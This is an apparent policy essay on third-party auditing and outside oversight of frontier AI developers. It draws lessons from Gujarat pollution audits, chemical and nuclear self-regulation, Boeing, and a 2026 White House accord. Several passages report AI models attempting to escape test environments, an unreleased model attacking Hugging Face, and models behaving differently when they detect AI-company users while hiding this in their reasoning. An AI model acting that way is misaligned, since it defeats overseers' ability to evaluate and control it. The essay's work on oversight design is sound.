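Without knowing what the three researchers shared and with whom, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fired them for breaching confidentiality or for criticising the company. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to provide this information by 13 November. A company is entitled to enforce confidentiality, but one that wanted to punish critics would give the same explanation. The researchers say the firings have frightened their former colleagues. If so, fewer warnings will come out of OpenAI, and its record will look better even if its conduct stays the same.

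## Audit experiments and the record of other industries

Leaks and lawsuits usually reveal a company's failure after the damage has happened. A third-party audit, in which an organisation that the company does not own or run examines its conduct or systems, could find the problem sooner. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor, and can hire someone else next year, can influence what the auditor writes. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Indian textile factories.

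### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits the plant three times, measures the pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the results to the plant and the state's pollution board. The rules look strict because auditors must renew their certificates every two years, can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificates for filing a false report.

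The plants hired the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. For that fee, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the pollution board to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in two industrial regions, Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010 they put 233 plants, chosen at random, into a treatment group and left the other 240 under the usual system. The treatment had four parts:

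- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the readings showed.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

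Late in the second year, the engineers also took readings at a sample of plants under the usual system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups. The table shows the share of readings within the legal limit, calculated from the paper's regression estimates.

| Group | According to the engineers | According to the auditors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
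| Usual system | 56% | 85% | 29 points |
| Treatment | 62% | 67% | 5 points |

The treatment cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the usual system, auditors also tended to choose numbers that wouldn't attract attention. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. This continued to a lesser extent in the treatment group, where the figures were 39% and 14%.

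In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the treatment group than at one in the control group, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured emissions themselves and found that plants in the treatment group also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings.

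The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that reduced their pollution were mostly those far above it. This fits how the pollution board punished violations. The board threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases when the plant exceeded the limit by more than ten times, but in fewer than 10% of cases when it was less than 50% over. Plants seem to have responded to honest audits only when the board was likely to punish the violations reported.

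The experiment can't show which parts of the treatment caused the effects, because every treatment plant got the whole package. The parts depend on each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can simply keep the money. One who faces checks but still needs the plant to rehire them has a reason to be lenient, and one whom the state assigns at too low a fee can't afford to take the readings. There is some evidence that the bonus mattered, since the pollution that auditors reported at treatment plants jumped just when it began. But the researchers didn't randomise its timing, so something else may have contributed.

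Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. Their results cover only two years, and they warn that over a longer period the engineers might start colluding with the auditors.

### The chemical industry's promises

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The reputation of American chemical companies was already falling, and the share of the public with a favourable opinion of them dropped from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 their trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its codes contained over 100 management practices, such as working continually to reduce waste.

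The codes didn't specify how much waste a company had to cut. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress, and for at least the first ten years the association expelled no members for falling short. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI developers' safety frameworks have much the same design.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. It used the emissions that 3,606 plants at about 1,500 firms had reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. Comparing total emissions would have been unfair to big plants and makers of dirty products, so King and Lenox scored each plant by the difference between its actual emissions and an estimate of what a plant of its size and type would normally emit that year. They then averaged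 the scores of each firm's plants and compared how members and non-members changed over time.

Firms that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same industry, the adverse selection that theorists predict for schemes without checks. They were also larger and better known. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members.

The finding that members improved more slowly than non-members is less certain than it sounds. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a method that relies on firms joining or leaving the programme. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme hadn't sped up members' improvement than that it had slowed them down. Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully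 advertise large reductions that it would probably have made anyway.

An industry spokesman quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) replied that a modern management system had since replaced the programme's old codes. From 2005, members also had to get certificates from outside auditors.

Certification seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. These studies measure only what certification added. The programme may already have prevented some accidents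 before 2005, and the studies could have missed a small effect of certification.

One likely reason for the disappointing results is that the auditors certified a company's management system rather than its emissions. They checked that it had a process for setting environmental goals and tracking progress towards them, so a company with modest goals could pass if it kept good records.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

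American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. It is the usual example of self-regulation that works. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that all US utilities with a nuclear plant belong to it. Ho Nieh, who chairs the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho that INPO's inspections were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

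INPO's inspection teams include staff from other utilities, who know where problems tend to go unnoticed. INPO scores each plant from 1 to 5, and the score affects what the plant pays for insurance. After a serious event at one plant, INPO can issue recommendations that all members must follow. In its first 15 years, it persuaded some companies to shut down plants, or delay starting them, until they had fixed particular safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

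Utilities accept this partly because they would have to pay for each other's accidents. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* sets out the current rules. The damaged plant's insurance covers the first $500 million of claims from the public. If claims exceed that, the owner of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to $158 million per reactor, or about $166 million with a surcharge for the worst cases. A company with ten reactors could therefore owe nearly $1.7 billion for an accident at another company's plant. It would also suffer if the accident turned the public against nuclear power.

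GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office, pointed out that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal authority over utilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC then ordered one shutdown. They contrast this with the chemical industry's Responsible Care program and quote the scholar Joseph Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

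The evidence for INPO's success is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. Since every utility joined, researchers have no comparison group, and plants might have become safer anyway through experience and stricter government rules. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, and it wrote the part of the NRC document that describes its achievements. The NRC's praise is better evidence, although the NRC also benefits from INPO's good reputation. Camacho reports that Nieh has justified plans for fewer government inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has objected to replacing the NRC's engineering inspections with self-assessments by the plants.

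INPO is now having trouble recruiting. The US Department of Energy chose nine companies for a pilot programme of new reactors, and by April 2026 only one had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. One of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because INPO's methods might not suit small reactors. Only owners of reactors of 100 megawatts or more have to join the shared insurance pool, so the owner of a much smaller one wouldn't have to pay for another owner's accident. Some of these start-ups may join later, since most have never built a reactor. But their hesitation suggests that utilities joined INPO more because of the utilities' own circumstances than because of INPO's merits.

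### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator can also fail by relying too much on the company it oversees. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates part of an aircraft's certification to the manufacturer's employees. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

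The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed engineers' faulty assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's investigators found that Boeing had not classified MCAS, its new flight-control software, as critical to safety. This helped the company avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training, according to findings quoted by Good Morning America. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reported that the FAA had also sometimes overruled its own technical experts.

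The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report. Stephen Dickson, the head of the FAA, told Congress that the certification system was not broken, though it could improve. Two crashes of one model can't prove that delegation always fails, and a regulator that did all the work itself would need many more engineers. But aviation had detailed safety standards, very few large manufacturers and a regulator that could ground a plane, and these were not enough when people paid by Boeing did some of the regulator's checking. The same conflict of interest corrupted the audits in Gujarat.

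### How far the lessons apply to AI

The engineers in Gujarat could expose a false report because they and the auditors measured the same thing in the same way. The limit for airborne particles, for example, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre of chimney gas. There is no comparable unit for the risk that an AI model will help someone build a weapon, so two competent teams could test the same model and disagree about the danger.

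Many of AI developers' promises are easier to check, such as promises to run a test before release or to act on alerts from their monitoring systems. Outside experts could also repeat a random sample of a developer's tests on the same version of the model. Backchecks could therefore verify developers' conduct and test results, even though they can't yet establish how dangerous a model is.

Nuclear operators also have to prevent disasters too rare to count, so the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) studies smaller events. Members must report the most urgent ones within six working days, and INPO passes the lessons on to other plants. AI developers could do the same, since their models' attempts to escape from test environments have given them plenty of small events to study.

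**Number of firms.** There are few enough frontier developers for each to watch the others closely, as nuclear utilities do, whereas Responsible Care had 130 member firms in its first full year. But King and Lenox note that government regulation limited competition between the utilities. AI developers compete fiercely, and one that has an accident may lose customers to its rivals. No AI law makes those rivals help pay for the damage. They would still suffer if a disaster led to harsh new rules for everyone, but chemical companies also shared a reputation, and that didn't make Responsible Care effective.

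AI developers would also find it harder to punish each other. Antitrust law often restricts the penalties competitors can agree to impose, and a developer that disliked the rules could leave the group, much as the reactor start-ups have stayed out of INPO.

A textile plant changes little in the ten days between the auditor's visit and the engineers' visit. But AI developers release models so quickly that an annual audit may describe ones they have already replaced. Auditors could concentrate on procedures that last longer, such as how the company monitors its models and who can stop a release. But unless they also tested whether those procedures worked, their audits would resemble those that achieved so little in the chemical industry.

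A new auditor would also need time to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor to a complicated business for longer than a year. This should work for AI too, as long as the developer can't choose or dismiss the auditor.

Gujarat's auditors compared plants with limits set by the state, and INPO's inspectors compare nuclear plants with standards shared by the whole industry. An auditor who compares an AI developer with its own safety framework can discover that it broke a promise, but not that the promise was too weak. The closest parallel, Responsible Care, is not encouraging.

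Under Illinois's audit law, developers hire their own auditors. Unlike INPO, the law requires them to publish the results, so outsiders may notice when an audit looks too lenient. A favourable audit could still be misleading, as in Gujarat, where auditors hired by the plants reported that 85% of readings were within the limit.

In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's pollution board cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants in the sample. The EU's AI Office has comparable power, since it can have a model withdrawn from the market. California's maximum fine is tiny for a company that earns billions. If the Gujarat results apply to AI, an honest audit would do more to change a developer's conduct in Europe than in California, provided the AI Office is willing to use its powers.

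The AI Office also needs enough experts to judge audits itself. If its small evaluation unit has to rely on a developer's employees to tell it whether a model is safe, the office will be in much the same position as the FAA was with Boeing.

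## The argument for oversight outside the company

Gujarat's auditors and the Boeing employees who helped certify the 737 MAX both had to judge a company that paid them. Critics of self-regulation conclude that somebody outside the company should check what AI developers do, and should have the power to act on the findings. Their argument has four premises:

1. A developer's interests can diverge from the public's.
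2. Outsiders cannot verify a developer's conduct from what it publishes.
3. A developer can change its promises alone.
4. An outside overseer would do better.

Even if all the complaints about developers are true, outside oversight might not be justified, because the overseer could have worse faults. Most of the serious disagreement is therefore about whether an overseer would do better. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a useful test of the argument, since its signatories agreed to let auditors in but kept most decisions about the audits for themselves.

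### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the Accord on 29 September 2026 with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The document has fewer than 400 words and four substantive points, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Each point is a layer of control that every signatory promises to set up. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the wording:

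- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking other systems "in unintended ways".
- **An internal team.** Its members make sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** This outsider assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
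- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and oversee the response.

Zuckerberg was the main author of the pledge. The idea came from a conversation with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). Zuckerberg discussed it with Huang and sent round a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although Jeff Bezos and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, were at the lunch. Both companies had signed the 2023 White House commitments.

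The Accord has no penalties and initially had no dates. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The text leaves open the possibility of making the four steps law.

Dates followed on 3 December, after the companies met a government task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company agreed to do.

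| What the company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene its independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

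There is no date by which an audit must be finished, so a company could hire an auditor in December 2026 and receive the first report in 2029 without missing a deadline.

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, defended the Accord by saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", Basu reported, and Zuckerberg used the same words. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the Accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety.

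The Accord has some practical advantages. The signatories have promised to hire auditors at least a year before any state requires it, since Illinois will not require audits until 2028. The dates came about nine weeks after the signing, which suggests that "a start" was more than a slogan. Fierce competitors also accepted the same list, which makes it a little easier for each of them to spend money on controls. However, Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

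### Divided interests

Huang's case for the Accord was that "safety is how trust is earned". The serious argument behind this is that if a developer's model causes a disaster, its customers will leave and its victims will sue. Besides California's lawsuit, OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Perhaps companies need no overseer, because markets and courts already make them careful.

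But markets and courts can't take more from a company than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion could release a model today or spend another month and $1 billion on tests. Releasing it today carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that does $5 trillion of damage and bankrupts the company. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the public would want the tests, while the company's expected loss is only $500 million, so a purely self-interested company would skip them.

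If the worst possible accident would do $200 billion of damage and the company had to pay for all of it, the company and the public would both calculate the expected damage as $200 million. Neither would pay $1 billion to avoid it. Lawsuits can therefore align a company's interests with the public's for accidents that the company can afford, but they work much less well for the catastrophes that safety frameworks are supposed to prevent.

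Competition can also set a developer's interests against the public's. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that on 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and proposed that outside evaluators work inside frontier developers to confirm that they had slowed down. These checks would be unnecessary if each developer's own interests led it to a safe pace. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center blamed "race dynamics" for unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the public.

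The claim that interests can diverge doesn't imply that executives are insincere, and it doesn't rest on public opinion. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. That worry is a political problem for the companies, but it doesn't show that interests diverge, because people can distrust a company whose interests match their own.

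### What outsiders can't see

Outsiders can assess companies to some extent using safety frameworks, model cards, incident reports and leaks, and anyone can put questions to a released model. If the problem is a lack of information, the simplest remedy might be to require companies to publish more, as California has done, without adding an overseer.

More disclosure would help, but companies should keep some facts secret, such as the layout of a security system or the details of a test on making pathogens. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public transparency isn't enough, both for this reason and because much of the evidence needs an expert to interpret it. An auditor who has promised confidentiality could examine the secret material and publish a conclusion. This is probably the best argument for having an auditor as well as disclosure laws.

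Testing released models also misses a lot. The model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face was not available to customers. Even a released model may behave differently for a tester. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying the identity of the supposed user. The effects were small on average, but when the supposed user worked at an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously and to reason at greater length and more critically. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does, which makes the change in behaviour harder to spot.

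An auditor who only runs tests could therefore get an unrepresentative result. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample what a model does "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling can't reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor would probably want to combine testing and sampling. But the records of ordinary use belong to the developer, so an outsider can't sample them without its permission.

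### Promises that one company can change

Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their safety frameworks without anyone else's consent. They had reasonable grounds for some of the changes, such as Anthropic's removal of a safety margin that nobody could measure. Because the field changes so quickly, holding a company to a fixed promise may do more harm than letting the company revise it.

But a company can act quickly without deciding alone. An overseer could let a developer replace a broken test within days and still ask for its reasons before the change took effect. California's SB 53 requires developers to explain their changes publicly but doesn't require anyone's approval, so the public has no way to prevent a change.

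Six companies signed the Accord together and in public, so withdrawing from it would be embarrassing, but lowering a standard would be much easier. The standards due by 31 January 2027 are each company's own internal ones, and a company that weakened them in February would still have met the deadline. The main deterrent would be President Trump's displeasure, which is hard to predict, as his changes of mind over the June executive order showed. A company might also expect the White House to be more lenient with its friends than with its critics.

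### Would an outside overseer do better?

People who accept the argument so far may still doubt that an outside overseer would help. It could be captured by the industry, work too slowly, know too little, or make secrets easier to steal.

Outside overseers could be captured too. Brockman, who signed the Accord for OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times. An overseer who reports to the president would have an obvious conflict of interest, though the gift doesn't prove that the administration would be lenient with OpenAI. Private evaluators may become attached to the staff of the company they evaluate. Under Amodei's proposal, they would work alongside Anthropic's staff with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Chiodo predicted that they would go to staff drinks on Friday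 nights and come to see the employees almost as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

A partly captured overseer can still be better than none, as Carpenter and Moss argue about weak capture in general. Rotating evaluators between companies would also make friendships with company staff less of a problem, though each new evaluator would have to learn the company's systems.

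Rotating auditors makes it harder to catch problems quickly, because an auditor who knows the company and works in its offices can notice a problem in days, while one who visits once a year may notice it too late. Amodei's embedded evaluators would be fast but somewhat less independent. One compromise is to have embedded evaluators watch the daily work and a separate team with no social ties to the company repeat a sample of their checks.

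Trump raised the problem of expertise after signing the Accord, telling reporters that it was "very hard" for an outsider to get into such complex models. Chiodo believes that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because auditors can't audit a role they don't understand. Few people have these skills, and developers want to hire them too, so this shortage may be the hardest practical obstacle to good oversight.

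However, two OpenAI employees had warned executives about the weak monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in, so the failure was not due to a lack of expertise. An auditor of ordinary competence could have asked what happened to the warning. Outside experts, such as those at the UK's AI Security Institute, have also discovered incidents themselves.

Security is a good reason to limit what auditors can carry away. Each new copy of a model's weights gives thieves another target, and an evaluator with broad access could leak secrets or sell them. Auditors can reduce the danger by working on the developer's computers. They can also answer many questions, such as whether staff acted on an alert, without the weights.

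But a company can also use security as an excuse. Amodei wants evaluators to be free to publish their findings, while Anthropic keeps the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any such right defeats the purpose, and Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Anthropic does have secrets it should protect. A regulator or judge who saw the full text could decide whether a redacted passage contained one, and then neither the company nor its critics would have to trust the other's motives.

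These objections are better reasons to design an overseer carefully than to have none, since developers checking themselves are also prone to leniency and haste. But a check so poor that it reassures people without finding anything could leave the public worse off than before, because legislators may stop worrying and customers may stop asking questions.

### What makes an audit informative

A favourable report is informative only if the auditor would have written a different one about a worse company. Suppose 50 of 100 companies have sound controls and 50 have a serious weakness. A lenient auditor passes all the sound companies and 40 of the weak ones. Since 40 of its 90 favourable reports are about weak companies, a favourable report lowers the chance that a company is weak only from 50% to 44%.

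A strict auditor passes 45 of the sound companies and only 5 of the weak ones, so 5 of its 50 favourable reports, or 10%, are wrong. The two auditors might issue certificates with identical wording, so a reader has to judge the auditors by how they work. It helps to ask who chooses and pays the auditor, what it may see, which standard it applies, who reads its report, and what happens after an unfavourable one.

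Under the Accord, each company picks its own auditor and can presumably switch later. The experiment in Gujarat showed how badly this arrangement can distort the results. The Accord also doesn't define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*, so two developers could both meet their commitments with assessments of very different quality. Desai also warns against letting a firm review controls that it helped to design.

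Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments of this kind. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary associated with the audit firm A-LIGN, also calls for rules on auditors. Established firms would profit from such rules, because they could meet demanding qualifications more easily than new competitors. The commentary acknowledges this, arguing that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut. Stigler would have recognised the request as an attempt to control entry to the market. The rules may still be good policy, since a developer that wants a lenient audit will look for a cheap auditor with few scruples, and the evidence from Gujarat doesn't come from anyone who sells audits.

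In the Accord, the companies have not promised to show their auditors anything in particular. An auditor might need the model's weights, internal test results, records of simulated attacks and incident reports. Chiodo thinks conversations with staff matter most, and says that handing an auditor a million documents is as useless as handing over none. The OpenAI case supports this view, because an auditor who read only the incident records might have missed the two employees' emails, while one who could talk to anyone in confidence might have heard about them.

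An audit's scope matters as much as access, since even a perfect review of the single week that OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine might have missed the earlier warnings. An auditor should be able to widen the investigation if the evidence warrants it, and should at least report what the company excluded.

The Accord's weakest part is its audit standard. Auditors will assess whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a developer designs a monitoring system to review 1% of what its agents do, and the system reliably does so, the auditor can truthfully report that it works as intended, although the other 99% goes unreviewed.

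The deadlines add to this difficulty because companies have to hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards in place. A company could sensibly ask its new auditor for advice on the standards, but the auditor would then be reviewing its own work, which is the conflict Desai describes.

There is no agreed standard for the companies to adopt. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against rules that apply to every company, but there is no equivalent for a rigorous AI audit, as Krywko notes. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, similarly complains that the Illinois law requires an audit by a profession that doesn't exist yet. That profession may be starting to form. An accountants' association and the AI Underwriting Company have announced a service that combines a SOC 2 examination, a common review of a company's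 data controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The service could become a model for checking procedures, though testing an agent that a business has bought is much easier than judging whether a new frontier model could help with a biological attack.

Under the Accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's own directors. Independent directors may be stricter than managers, but their duty is to the company and its shareholders. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so he can replace directors who become inconvenient. The board could also keep a bad report to itself. If auditors also sent it to a regulator, someone without a stake in the company's profits would know about the problem, and the company could still keep its secrets from the public.

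After a bad report, the internal team is supposed to fix the problem while the committee monitors the work. If the company ignores the auditor, the only consequence is that its directors know. US consumer protection law might, in principle, give an outsider some leverage. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so a developer that advertised an audit it had never commissioned would risk legal action. But as Duball observed, Trump left out the Commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, naming the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA.

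### Other ways to organise oversight

Governments could give better answers to the five questions through a state regulator, government testing institutes, or the licensed private bodies that Dean Ball proposed in 2025. The table compares these options.

| Question | EU AI Office | Government testing institutes | Ball's private verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the examiner? | The European Commission | The government, but the developer decides whether to take part | The developer, from bodies that the government has licensed |
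| What may the examiner see? | Documents and the model itself, on demand | Whatever the developer agrees to share | Whatever the verifier requires for a certificate |
| Against which standard? | The AI Act | The institute's own tests | The verifier's standards |
| Who reads the result? | The Office | The developer and the government, sometimes the public | The verifier, whose work the government reviews |
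| What follows from a bad one? | Orders, fines or withdrawal from the EU market | Nothing compulsory | Loss of the certificate and its legal protection |

The EU AI Office has the strongest powers. If a developer's documents aren't enough to determine whether it is complying, the Office can request access to the model through an API or to its source code, and it can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access or supplying misleading information, so lying to the Office is much riskier than exaggerating in a blog post.

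The Office's main weakness is its small staff. Its thirty-six evaluators can't follow every frontier developer closely, and the outside experts who could help them are scarce and in demand elsewhere. The Office also has the most leverage over models on the European market. It is less clear what it could do about a model that an American company uses only internally, such as the unreleased one that attacked Hugging Face.

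Government testing institutes have more technical staff but much less power. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart examine models that developers choose to share. A developer can't dismiss an institute's staff, but it can stop cooperating, so an institute that publishes harsh findings may get less access next time. The UK institute has reported unwelcome findings anyway. Its staff could do more if a regulator could require developers to give them access, and the regulator would then not need to build a second team of experts.

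Ball's plan is meant to provide expertise without a large new agency. A legislature would create a public body to license private verifiers. Each verifier would write safety standards and regularly audit the developers that chose to join. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over misuse unless they had been reckless or deceitful. The government would also review the verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that ignored violations. Private verifiers could pay competitive salaries and update their standards faster than a legislature can amend a law. They could also try different standards, which is valuable when nobody knows which ones work.

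In exchange, Ball's plan removes some of the legal liability that protects the public, and critics object to this. Pascal, in his comments on the Accord, listed "robust legal liability" first among the things that would reduce AI's harms. Suppose the fear of lawsuits leads developers to take precautions that prevent 40% of the harm from misuse. If certified developers stopped taking them, the verifiers would have to prevent that much harm to leave the public no worse off.

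The small number of frontier developers would also make verifiers dependent on individual clients. If six developers divided their business equally among three verifiers, a verifier that lost one client would lose half its income, so it would have a strong reason to be lenient. The threat of losing its licence would discourage leniency, but a government might hesitate to close a verifier if doing so left two of the country's largest AI companies without certificates. Assigning verifiers to developers at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would remove most of the commercial pressure, but it would also eliminate the competition that Ball wants.

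Illinois chose compulsory audits instead. Its bill passed with broad support, according to Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Developers can't avoid an audit by declining to join a scheme, and they don't get protection from lawsuits in return. But they choose their own auditors, as under the Accord. Legislators could fix this by having the state assign the auditors and collect the fees, without rewriting the rest of the law.

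Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to work out what a good audit would involve. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues defined frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would need deep and secure access to information that isn't public. Such an audit goes further than the Accord, because an auditor who applies an outside standard can conclude that a company's controls are inadequate even when they work as intended.

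The paper also proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. The lowest level covers audits of a particular system over a limited period. At the highest level, auditors would verify a company's conduct continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tried to deceive them. The level describes how thorough the audit is, so a dangerous developer could undergo a very thorough audit and fail it. If the Accord's signatories had to state the level of each audit, customers could tell whether a company had been audited for two weeks or inspected all year.

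Higher levels would also make the practical problems harder. Continuous verification needs more of the scarce experts and gives them more access to secrets, which increases the risk of a leak. The paper's many contributors come from 27 organisations, none of them a frontier developer, including universities, METR and the free-market Abundance Institute. Some of the organisations, such as Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, evaluate, certify or insure products, so they might gain from a larger audit market. According to the paper, contributors don't necessarily agree with every claim, so the long list of names shows wide interest in auditing but not a consensus on this design.

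National rules would leave gaps even if they worked well, because a developer can train a model in one country and sell it in another. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek commitments on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. If their governments agreed on how to audit developers, a developer could undergo one inspection that every government accepted, and no government would have to fear that only its own companies were losing time to inspections.

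Twenty governments with such different interests may also produce an agreement as vague as the Accord. "Independent checks" could mean inspectors with a right of entry, or an auditor hired by the company whose report only its directors read. Trump opposes federal limits on AI development and has said he doesn't want to cooperate much with China, so the weaker meaning is more likely for now. In September a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated British AI bill, but Burnham has indicated that the international principles should come first. Britain's Security Institute may therefore have to keep asking developers for access during the negotiations.

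## Who should decide on access to models

Auditors and regulators can't judge a model they aren't allowed to examine. Developers now decide, mostly alone, who may study their models and who may use a model they consider too dangerous for general release. A researcher wants to learn how the model behaves and publish the findings, while a bank that uses the model to find flaws in its own software wants to fix them and may prefer not to disclose them.

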